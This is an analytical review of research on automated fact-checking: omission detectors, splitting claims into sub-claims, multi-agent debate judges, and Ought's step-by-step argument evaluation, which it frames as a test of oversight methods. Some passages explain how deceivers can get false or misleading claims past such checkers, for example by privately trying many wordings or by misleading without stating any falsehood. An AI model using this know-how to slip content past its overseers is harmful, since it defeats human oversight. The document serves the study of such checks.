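*Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a politician who truthfully claims to have reduced the national debt by 15%, but doesn't mention that it had risen by 20% earlier in the same term. If the debt began at 100 billion, it rose to 120 billion and then fell to 102 billion. The claim implies that the country owes less than it did when the politician took office, but it owes 2% more. The earlier rise is critical because it makes the implied conclusion false. The claim also leaves out who lent the money, but that wouldn't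 affect the conclusion.

### True stories about vaccines

Half-truths can do more harm than outright falsehoods if many more people see them. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how Facebook posts had affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the researchers surveyed thousands of people to measure how 130 vaccine headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links posted in the first three months of 2021, and weighted each link by its number of views.

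Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view, but received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. The researchers estimated that these links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, and that unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. More than 50 million users saw a single *Chicago Tribune* story, headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine".

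That headline leaves out a comparison with people who hadn't been vaccinated. Suppose 20 in every million healthy adults die in any two-week period. If 10 million of them were vaccinated, about 200 would die within two weeks even with a vaccine that had no effect. A checker who confirmed only that the doctor had died, and when, would approve the headline.

The 46-fold difference is an extrapolation from what people said they intended to do, and it doesn't measure omission alone. The unflagged stories may include false ones that fact-checkers missed. According to MIT Sloan, websites rated as low in credibility received 5.1% of the views, or about 138 million, so those sites may account for part of the effect.

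### Comparing a post with other coverage

With news, a checker can often find the missing fact in another outlet's report of the same event. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, built a detector called OmiGraph on this idea. It works in five steps:

1. It gathers news from the previous three days and selects the items most similar to the post it is checking.
2. It cuts the post and the other news into segments of about a sentence.
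3. A language model compares the two sets of segments, picks out information that the post seems to omit, and suggests a motive, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions".
4. The system links the segments in a graph. The suggested motives label the links between the post and the other news, and further links join segments from the same source.
5. A neural network passes information along the links, and the system combines the result with an ordinary misinformation detector's to classify the post as real or fake.

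Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, label the links with the missing fact instead of a motive. Their system, of the same name, retrieves three articles from the previous week and pairs each one with each sentence of the post. For each pair, a language model writes a short phrase stating a fact that is in the article but not in the sentence, or reports that nothing is missing. For a post about a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters, it might write that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings. A person can check such a phrase against the article, which is much easier than checking a supposed motive.

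Both teams used the same data: 6,483 English posts from Twitter and fact-checking websites, 39,066 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, and almost 1.6 million news articles for comparison. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for real and fake posts. BERT is a small language model that researchers often train to classify text.

| System | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 71.1% | 78.5% |
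| BERT with OmiGraph | 75.3% | 84.1% |
| OmiGraph with the detector that suited it best | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Latent Causal Void | 78.6% | 88.7% |
| Latent Causal Void without the missing facts | 75.7% | 86.0% |
| Latent Causal Void without any other coverage | 74.2% | 84.4% |

Latent Causal Void benefited most from other coverage, and much of that benefit came from stating the missing facts. OmiGraph did worse when Wang and colleagues removed the motives or treated each news item as a single unit instead of cutting it into segments. Splitting helped in that case, probably because it let the system match a sentence with the particular detail missing from it.

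OmiGraph improved nine detectors by an average of 5.4 points across the two languages. The largest gain, 17 points, was for a language model with no training on the English posts. With OmiGraph, that model reached 72.6%, only slightly more than BERT alone, so much of its gain probably came from OmiGraph's training rather than from detecting omissions.

The comparison between the two systems is also uncertain. Li and colleagues copied OmiGraph's scores from its paper because they had no faithful version to run. Some of the English figures are also inconsistent. With two classes, accuracy has to lie between the two F1 scores, but Li and colleagues report 80.8% accuracy with F1 scores of 79.3% and 78.0%. The OmiGraph result they compare it with has the same problem.

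The labels in these datasets record whether a post was misinformation, not whether it left something out, so the scores don't show how often either system found a real omission. Some of OmiGraph's published examples are doubtful. For example, one honest post described an electricity company's safety inspection, and OmiGraph suggested that its author had left out news of power shortages to avoid worrying people. The instructions given to the system's language model encourage such guesses by stating that omissions are intentional.

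Wang and colleagues also tried OmiGraph without outside news. Instead, they asked a language model to guess what each English post had left out. With these guesses, BERT's score rose from 71.1% to 73.4%. It reached 74.2% when the model also received a list of eight common kinds of omission, such as missing comparisons and missing points of view. A checker can therefore use general knowledge to work out what to look for, such as trials on a wet floor, but can't use it to establish that the company ran any.

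Latent Causal Void's method could also produce many false omissions in a long report. It looks for what each sentence lacks, but a fact missing from one sentence may be in the next. This rarely matters in the tests, because the English posts average only about 1.4 sentences.

### Does splitting make omissions harder to notice?

A judge who sees only one claim has less reason to ask what is missing, but a narrow search can turn up an omitted fact by accident. For example, someone checking whether the national debt fell by 15% would probably find a chart that also showed an earlier rise that the text left out.

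In 2025, Tang and colleagues tested several fact-checkers on 2,000 political claims from PolitiFact, 406 of them half-truths. They gave the checkers the evidence from PolitiFact's own articles, without the verdicts, so the test measured whether the checkers would notice that a claim left out a fact in the evidence, not whether they could find that fact themselves.

| Checker | What it judges | Half-truths it recognised | Correct "half-true" labels |
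|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | Subtasks | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| HiSS | Smaller claims | 37.9% | 53.7% |
| QACheck | Sub-questions | 54.4% | 24.3% |
| Flan-T5 | The whole claim | 27.3% | 44.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The whole claim | 63.8% | 45.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning about the whole claim recognised the most half-truths. QACheck recognised the second most, but only 24.3% of its "half-true" labels were correct, compared with about 20% for random labelling.

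However, the two checkers also ran on different models. HiSS, which splits the claim, used GPT-3.5-turbo and had an F1 score of 44.4% for half-truths, while step-by-step reasoning used GPT-4o-mini and scored 52.8%. When Tang and colleagues reported results for both methods on GPT-4o-mini in 2026, HiSS scored 51.2% and step-by-step reasoning scored 52.8%, so most of the apparent disadvantage of splitting disappeared.

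Giving the checkers a reason to look for omissions made a larger difference. The 2025 paper introduced TRACER, a method for reconsidering another checker's verdict. It first separates the evidence a claim includes from the evidence it leaves out. It then lists the claim's implied conclusion and the assumptions behind it. For example, a claim that record low unemployment proves a government's policies are working might depend on the new jobs being secure and on people not having given up looking for work. For each assumption, TRACER checks whether the conclusion would be less likely if the assumption were false. It then looks for omitted evidence about the assumptions that matter.

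One of the test claims was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." HiSS labelled it true, because bills had risen. TRACER took it to imply that Obama's policies were to blame, found that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the label to half-true.

With TRACER, step-by-step reasoning recognised 79.3% of half-truths and HiSS recognised 66.8%, but their F1 scores were almost equal, at 60.2% and 60.5%. Writing down the implied conclusion raised HiSS's F1 from 44.4% to 50.9%, and dividing that conclusion into assumptions raised it to 61.2%. The last step, discarding assumptions that didn't matter, lowered F1 slightly but improved the results for true and false claims. Splitting a claim can therefore help a checker notice omissions if the checker splits what the claim implies as well as what it states.

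The 2026 paper introduced RADAR, which must search for its own evidence. One AI agent, the "politician", argues for the claim, another, the "scientist", looks for missing context, and a judge decides between them. RADAR's F1 for half-truths was 56.5%, compared with 41.5% for a single agent with the same evidence. Retrieving 20 passages instead of 1 raised F1 from 41.8% to 61.5% on a sample of 150 claims.

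A judge that is given the missing fact may still not treat it as important. One claim was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He did so in 2012, ten years before the war that readers would probably have in mind. In a version of RADAR with an advocate and a critic, the critic pointed out the date, but the judge still labelled the claim true because it was factually accurate. When a politician and a scientist took those roles, the judge labelled it half-true.

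The evidence gives little support to the idea that splitting a claim makes omissions much harder to notice. The material the checker is given to read and its instructions on what to look for seem to matter more. But these tests used short political claims. Splitting a long report removes much more context, and a judge who sees only one of its sentences may not know what conclusion the report suggests. The tests also don't show whether searching claim by claim finds more omitted facts than searching for the text as a whole.

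Looking harder for omissions can also lead a checker to mislabel true claims, since every text leaves something out. RADAR sometimes changed a true claim's label to half-true because of a minor objection. In the 150-claim sample, adding a third debater lowered F1 for true claims from 46.8% to 30.0% and did not improve detection of half-truths.

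## Does splitting claims make fact-checking more accurate?

Rearranged stories and half-truths are hard for a checker that works claim by claim, because each of their statements can be true. Splitting should do better on ordinary false claims, which contain at least one wrong statement and were not designed to fool the checker. Even on these claims, splitting raised accuracy by as much as 26 percentage points in some tests and lowered it by as much as 20 in others.

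### How a false statement can hide

Suppose the robot company claims that it tested the emergency stop in March, in 200 trials, on a wet floor. According to the log, the month and the number of trials are correct, but the floor was dry. A judge who gives one verdict on the whole claim may approve it because two of its three details are correct. A judge who checks only the floor is less likely to miss the error.

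*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives an example from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. Two of the claims say that a gene variant increases two processes in nerve cells. They differ only in the last part, where one says this delays the degeneration of certain cells and the other says this causes it. An AI judge approved both claims when it read them whole, although they contradict each other. Once the claims were split, it approved the two shared assertions but rejected the last part of one claim.

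CREDENCE splits a claim, then checks whether any names, numbers or dates have gone missing and tries to restore them. Tran and colleagues compared it with reading claims whole and with splitting them in the style of FActScore, using the same small model (Qwen3-8B) throughout:

| Dataset | Whole claim | Split by CREDENCE | Split in FActScore's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia facts) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
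| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (political statements) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (claims about COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

The way a program splits claims matters. FActScore's method often split claims into too many pieces and lost details. In one case it dropped the number from "1,000 years", and in another it turned what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of belief.

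Hidden false statements probably explain only part of the large gain on SciFact. Accuracy rose by 26 points, but Tran and colleagues counted only 12% of the claims as using a conjunction to join distinct assertions. Claims can combine assertions in other ways, but the rule for combining verdicts may also have helped. The paper describes this rule once as a majority vote and elsewhere as rejecting any claim with a refuted part. The example about nerve cells works only if one refuted part is enough to reject the claim, since a majority vote would have approved it by two to one. Rejecting claims this readily helps accuracy on SciFact because 124 of the 188 claims were false. A checker that rejected every claim would have scored 66%, well above the 54% achieved by checking claims whole.

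### Finding the right evidence for each part

A judge still needs evidence to check a simple sub-claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that evidence matters, using 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. A model split them into 1,169 sub-claims, about three per claim. Three annotators then read news articles from within two days of each event, labelled every sub-claim true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences that justified the label.

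The researchers left out claims that remained unverified and asked another model, Qwen3-14B, whether each of the rest was true or false. The model always saw the whole claim. In some versions it also saw the sub-claims, each followed by either its own highlighted sentences (matched evidence) or all the evidence for the claim, repeated each time. Some versions also included the annotators' labels.

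| What the model received with the claim | F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, with no sub-claims | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated, and correct labels | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence, and correct labels | 0.627 |

Matched evidence and correct labels together raised F1 by 0.0625. Matched evidence without labels scored slightly lower than no splitting, and the small gain from labels with repeated evidence could be due to chance. People had already checked every sub-claim to produce the labels and highlights, so 0.627 is closer to an upper limit than to what an automatic checker would achieve.

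Akhter and colleagues also tested two datasets without annotated sub-claims, so the model received no labels, and all the evidence was repeated after every sub-claim. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact it made no clear difference. Some of the loss on MMM-Fact may be due to the much longer input, since each claim had six to ten sources to repeat.

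In all these versions, one model saw all the parts together. The experiment therefore tested whether splitting helps a judge organise what it reads, not what happens when each judge sees only one part.

### Wrong labels and withheld ones

An automatic checker has to produce its own labels. When Qwen3-14B labelled each sub-claim separately, the final F1 with matched evidence fell from 0.627 to 0.596. With repeated evidence, it fell to 0.434, far below the score for reading claims whole. Matched evidence may have made it easier for the model to detect wrong labels.

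The kind of mistake also seemed to matter. Akhter and colleagues tried a second labeller, a small neural network that did worse on the sub-claims, with an F1 of 46% compared with Qwen's 57%. With matched evidence, however, its labels led to a final score of 0.584, almost the same as Qwen's. The small network labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. Qwen labelled 24% of sub-claims false, but only 28% of those were actually false.

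A confident wrong label does more damage than an abstention because it moves the final verdict in the wrong direction. Suppose an aggregator treats labels as right 90% of the time. A "false" label then multiplies the odds that the sub-claim is false by nine. If the label is wrong, equally strong evidence in the opposite direction is needed to restore the original odds. An "unverified" label leaves the odds unchanged and shows the overseer where to look for more evidence.

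The experiment only weakly supports this explanation. The cautious labeller's final score was no better than Qwen's and varied widely between runs. The labeller also identified only 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for Qwen. If an overseer treated "unverified" as harmless, almost every false statement would pass.

### How errors accumulate

When a checker accepts a claim only if it accepts every sub-claim, small error rates add up, as they do when honest texts are split into parts. With five sub-claims and independent judges who are each right 95% of the time, the checker accepts about 77% of true claims.

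Splitting doesn't reduce accuracy on false claims in the same way. If exactly one of the five sub-claims is false, the claim passes only if the judge checking that sub-claim accepts it and the other four judges make no mistakes. The chance of this is 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4%, so the checker rejects about 96% of these claims, though sometimes because a judge wrongly rejected a true sub-claim.

If half of all claims are true, the checker's overall accuracy is about 87%, so a single judge who reads whole claims and is right 90% of the time would do better than five judges who are each right 95% of the time. Each of the five would have to be right about 99% of the time for the checker to accept 95% of true claims.

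The result also depends on how often the judges make mistakes on the same claims. All five would be right 95% of the time if their mistakes always coincided, and 75% of the time if they never did.

Real judges can be much less accurate than this. In Akhter and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-14B was right 65% of the time when it called a verifiable sub-claim true or false. If its errors were independent, three such labels would all be right only 27% of the time.

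Rejecting a claim because one part is false isn't always sensible either. One of the tweets reported that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France while flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. There were 150 people on board, so one of the tweet's four sub-claims was false. The dataset still labels the tweet true, because the number was a minor error in an early report of a real crash. The same error could matter a lot in an insurance claim, and a judge who sees only the number can't tell which kind of document it came from.

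### Earlier tests and distracting questions

Earlier research found little benefit from splitting when checkers were given the evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested eight checkers on sentences written mostly by AI models, comparing each sentence with a source document. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and changed the other checkers' by −3.3 to +1.2 points, but made the checks two to four times as expensive. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) cites other research from 2024 that found splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones. That fits the small effect on GPT-4 and suggests that current models might gain little.

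Splitting proved more useful for training. *MiniCheck* broke sentences into facts, then built documents that supported all the facts but one. Small models trained on these examples learned to check every fact in a sentence without splitting it first. The best small model scored within a point of GPT-4 when it read whole sentences, and splitting the sentences lowered the small model's score by 1.4 points.

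Sub-claims can also help a checker find evidence. V, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *QUANTEMP*, collected 15,514 real claims involving numbers or dates. Searching for a claim's own words can miss evidence that the claim doesn't mention, so they also searched using sub-questions. One claim stated that families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan, but the figure applied only to the 8 million households in that income range whose taxes would rise, out of nearly 122 million. A search for how many families would pay more might find this, even if a search for "$794" did not.

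*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V et al., 2025) later used the same claims to test whether sub-questions help a model judge them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reasoned about each claim ten times, and another model chose the best attempt. Adding sub-questions lowered F1 from 53.2% to 51.8%, with the largest loss on claims with conflicting evidence. When the researchers instead took the most common of the ten verdicts, the sub-questions made almost no difference.

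Chungkham and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to sub-questions about side issues, which led the model to abandon correct reasoning. They call this reasoning drift. It also happens without sub-questions. In one case, one source put the money that Kenyans abroad sent home in 2021 at over 400 billion shillings, and another put it at $3.7 billion. The model decided that the sources disagreed, although the two amounts are roughly equal. Sub-questions may also have added little because ten attempts at reasoning already covered several aspects of a claim.

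### Learning how finely to split

The best size for a sub-claim depends on the model judging it. Lu and colleagues built claims containing up to 16 facts and measured how confident different models were in judging them. One model was most confident when it judged one fact at a time, and another when it judged four together.

They then trained a decomposer to suit a particular judge. At each step, it decides whether to split a sub-claim in two, and its reward is the resulting change in the judge's confidence. Confidence is the difference between the probabilities that the judge gives to "true" and "false". Suppose the judge gives a sub-claim a 70% chance of being true and a 30% chance of being false, so the judge's confidence is 0.4. If splitting produces two parts with confidences of 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the reward is 0.3.

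This reward doesn't require anyone to label the new sub-claims, but a judge can become more confident without becoming more accurate. On claims taken from Perplexity's answers, accuracy rose by 12 points on average. On claims from ChatGPT that contained four facts, the judge was more confident than with FActScore's method, but when it could look up evidence, its accuracy was 65%, compared with 84% for FActScore's method.

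Magomere and colleagues reward their decomposer for leading the judge to correct verdicts. They also reward it for meeting a checklist, which asks, for example, whether each sub-claim keeps the necessary qualifiers. Across six tests, they compared it with other methods:

| Method | Average number of sub-claims | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| FActScore | 22.9 | 64.3% |
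| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.4% |

Very coarse and very fine splitting both did worse, although the test of Lu and colleagues' method used different models. VeriScore scored within two points of the best result using a prompt and no special training, so training added little.

Magomere and colleagues trained a decomposer from scratch without the checklist, rewarding only good verdicts. It produced coarser splits and did worse on an unfamiliar dataset than a decomposer with no training. Coarse splits can also let false statements in long answers go unnoticed. On answers from Microsoft's Copilot, Lu and colleagues' method accepted 94% of the accurate answers but caught only 8% of the inaccurate ones. Magomere and colleagues' method caught 50% of the inaccurate answers but accepted only 61% of the accurate ones.

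The paper nevertheless reports a higher macro-F1 for the coarser method on these answers (67.6% versus 59.2%). With a catch rate of 8%, macro-F1 can't exceed about 56%, so the 67.6% must measure something else. Balanced accuracy is a safer measure, at 51% for the coarser method and 56% for the finer one.

### Claims written to get past the checker

None of these studies recorded whether a claim was meant to deceive. Some of the rumours and political statements were probably deliberate lies, and splitting can help expose a lie that contains a false statement. But a checker would do worse against someone who can practise than its accuracy on ordinary claims suggests. Suppose a checker misses 5% of false sentences, and a deceiver privately tries 20 wordings of the same falsehood. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

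A deceiver can also mislead without making any false statements, as in MontageLie, where checking claims one at a time did no better than guessing. On ordinary fact-checking data, a checker may even score higher by approving such texts. In their LIAR-PLUS test, Tran and colleagues counted political statements rated "half-true" as supported, so some of the 16-point gain from splitting may have come from approving half-truths.

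## Can judges who each see one step reject a false argument?

The steps of an argument depend on each other because the conclusion of one becomes evidence for the next, whereas a fact-checker can take the claims in a text in any order because each is true or false regardless of the others. In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment testing whether people can reject a false argument when each sees only one step. Ought hoped that untrained judges could eventually spot-check experts' arguments in fields they know nothing about.

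### Arguments about film reviews

In each trial, an Ought employee acting as the expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was that a film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims and supporting each with quotations from the review. Another expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step with rebuttal quotations.

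The result was a small tree with the main claim (the root claim) at the top, subclaims below it and quotations at the bottom. Ought called this a depth-2 tree. A depth-1 tree had only the root claim and quotations for and against it. At depth 0, judges saw the root claim alone.

At depth 2, some judges saw the root claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals. They had to estimate how likely the root claim was to be true, assuming the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. No judge saw the review. The second expert could give them some of its context, but could quote only about 200 characters per step.

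### The weakest-link rule

Ought counted a root claim as true only if the judges found every step in its tree likely to be valid. Under this weakest-link rule, judges who could recognise every bad step would reject every false root claim, because its tree must contain at least one bad step. If all the subclaims are true, the top step leads from true statements to a false one. If a subclaim is false, its own step leads from genuine quotations to a false statement.

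Some checkers of AI-written mathematics use the same rule. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) counts a solution as correct only if every step is correct, but its checker is also given the problem and the earlier steps when it judges each step.

The rule works less well when steps are only probable. Suppose a root claim depends on four subclaims and a final inference, each with an independent 80% chance of being true. Every step looks likely, but the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

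At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile, and passed the step if the result was above a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5% and the 50th is 25%. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges, and at the 1st percentile a single judge can almost veto a step.

### What the judges achieved

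Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them on depth-2 trees, which had 4.2 steps on average.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted. The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
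|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of a larger tree (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2 the judges accepted only one false claim, but they rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought had chosen the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. For depth 2 it chose the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. A typical tree received about 32 judgments, and one very low estimate was usually enough for the claim to be rejected.

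Other settings gave much worse results:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The figures in the middle row correspond to accepting 12 of the 24 true claims and 8 of the 25 false ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between the two acceptance rates about one time in six.

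The results depend so much on the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false, so an aggregator that averaged their estimates would have passed more false claims.

The experiment's 49 trees give reasonable evidence that judges who see one step can notice some bad arguments. Nine trees with false root claims contained a step that the judges found very weak (a 25th percentile below 25%), compared with one tree with a true root claim. But 49 trees are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Even if Ought had fixed its settings in advance, 10 true claims among 11 accepted would be consistent with a long-run precision from about 59% to nearly 100%. The experiment also cannot establish that depth 2 is better than depth 1,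 because the two differ by about one claim of each kind and some depth-2 judges had more text to read.

The experiment also can't measure how much splitting reduced accuracy, because no group of judges saw a whole tree or a whole review. Ought's employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, chose claims they thought suited small trees. Such trees are unlikely to contain an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

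### Evidence that was missing from the step

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. It lists nine false claims that passed at these settings, although its accuracy figures imply eight. In eight of the nine trees, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. Eight trees also contained steps that Ought considered too complex.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite China's ban. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they sound convincing, but none of them shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

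The judge had the claim and all four subclaims on one screen and could have noticed that the last step didn't follow, so splitting did not hide this gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no quotation expressed the flaw.

### Quotations that need the rest of the review

Lost context did more direct harm when a quotation supported a false claim on its own but not in the full review. Ought describes the claim as having a probability above 0.6 given the quotation alone, but below 0.1 given the full review as well.

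One such claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A reader who saw only these quotations could reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as remarks elsewhere in the review made clear. For example, the review mentioned that one of the activists was a college graduate. Ought found it hard to condense those remarks into a short quotation.

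A short rebuttal may not be enough to reject a false claim. Suppose the two quotations make the claim 70% likely, and the review contains five independent hints, each twice as likely to appear if the activists are adults. A rebuttal with room for one hint lowers the probability to 54%, so the claim still passes a 50% threshold. All five hints would lower it to 7%. The judge who answers 54% is correct given the evidence they were shown.

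Sometimes a quotation of about 300 characters would have been enough to rebut the claim, but in other cases the relevant context ran through the whole review, which might be 5,000 characters long. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) calls a type of task "witness-admitting" if a checker can confirm that an answer is wrong from a local excerpt, such as an algebra mistake in one line. Claims like the one about the activists lack this property because the context needed to rebut them is spread over the text.

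Quotations can also mislead in journalism. Song, Song and colleagues (2023) study headline quotations that change what the speaker meant in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*. They look for headline quotations that don't match the meaning of any quotation in the article. This requires the article as well as the headline, but the comparison is easier than Ought's because the article already marks the speaker's words as quotations.

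Ambiguous or figurative quotations contributed to three of Ought's nine wrongly accepted claims. In two of those three, Ought also doubted whether the root claim was false. The experiment therefore clearly explains how a judge can wrongly accept a claim when the relevant context is far from the quotation, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

The same difficulty made true claims harder to prove. At this setting judges rejected 12 true claims, and in six of those cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review described a decent woman called Ruth who endures a racist at work, a driver who blows smoke at the cars behind, and a stranger who spoils her book. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the film is good, but no single sentence gives much evidence of its quality, so an honest expert would struggle to prove the point with short quotations. Mistakes by the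 experts who built the trees also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

### Remedies that Ought proposed

Ought suggested letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims, which the expert could support with quotations and someone else could rebut. The expert could then have written that the activists were adults, or that nothing in the subclaims about China concerned the political statement. Ought also proposed simpler steps, larger trees, better training for judges, and having several people review each root claim before anyone built a tree for it. It hadn't tried any of these changes and said it couldn't be confident they would work.

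Of these, written rebuttals seem the most promising for dealing with lost context, because someone who has read everything can tell the judge what to look for. The judge would still have to decide whether to believe the rebuttal, and a dishonest expert could write a misleading one.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove that each extra check in a larger tree guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. In one of their examples, a correctly performed check passes a false claim at most 20% of the time, and the person checking makes a mistake about 2% of the time. The goal is to accept no more than 10% of false claims and reject no more than 20% of true ones. Any number of checks from two to eleven achieves this, but one check could accept too many false claims and twelve could reject too many true ones.

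This calculation holds only if every check has a good chance of exposing a false claim, however the arguer responds. Ought's steps didn't guarantee this. The argument for a false claim might have only one bad step, so checking the others wouldn't help, and the judge who saw the bad step might lack the context to recognise it.

### Later tests with people and summaries

Evans (2020) presented the experiment in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* as a way to learn whether AI safety methods based on splitting tasks were viable. Wei Dai, who had criticised Christiano's proposal, later commented on the update that the results didn't seem very conclusive, and could find no follow-up from Ought.

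Some later experiments showed judges the whole argument but didn't let them read the source. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one in which competitive debaters argued about a story that the judge hadn't read, using quotations that the system certified as genuine. But access to the source doesn't guarantee that arguments will help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people had 90 seconds with a passage and could click on a quotation to see it in context, but reading arguments for the possible answers did not make them more accurate.

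Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of the researchers on the 2020 experiment, returned to factored evaluation at Elicit, which makes an AI tool for searching academic papers. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) used language models as the judges. The method splits a summary into claims, has a model estimate the probability of each claim given the source, and multiplies the probabilities. Under multiplication, unlike the weakest-link rule, many small doubts can combine to produce a low score. When a model was limited to yes-or-no answers, the two rules gave the same result.

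The experiment used 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark in which some summaries contain a subtle fabrication. ChatGPT was 71.2% accurate when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, but 63.3% accurate when it listed and checked all the claims in one prompt. The stronger GPT-4 gained almost nothing from splitting, scoring 76.2% compared with 75.5% for step-by-step reasoning. These judges had the source document, whereas Ought's judges saw only quotations, so the experiment didn't test whether a judge can work without context from elsewhere in the document.

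George and Stuhlmüller also checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of research papers. They agreed with it every time it said a claim was supported, and 66% of the time when it said a claim was unsupported. The perfect agreement may overstate GPT-4's accuracy. *Factored Verification*, Elicit's announcement of the work, reports that people in a small sample at first missed over half of the real errors and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. When GPT-4 wrongly approved a claim, there was no criticism to alert people to the error. Non-expert contractors agreed with each other only 38% of the time about unsupported claims.

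### Later tests on mathematics

Judges are more likely to get the right context in mathematics, because a step usually depends on a few identifiable earlier ones. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had a model identify the earlier steps that each step relied on (its premises). The model then checked the step's logic against those premises alone. The table gives the share of steps it classified correctly in wrong solutions to school word problems.

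| Model | Context | Correct steps | Steps with a new error | Steps that inherit an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Removing irrelevant context made the models better at finding new errors. The larger gain, in the last column, came from the aggregator. A step that inherits an error looks valid by itself, so the aggregator used a simple rule to trace the links between steps and mark every step that depended on a mistake. The method also used separate prompts for different kinds of error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing context.

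Models were more likely to reject good steps when they were given only the premises. On competition problems, GPT-4o judged 98.6% of the steps in correct solutions to be correct when it was given all the earlier steps, and 91.8% when it was given only the premises. If its mistakes were independent, the weakest-link rule would accept a correct eight-step solution 89% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

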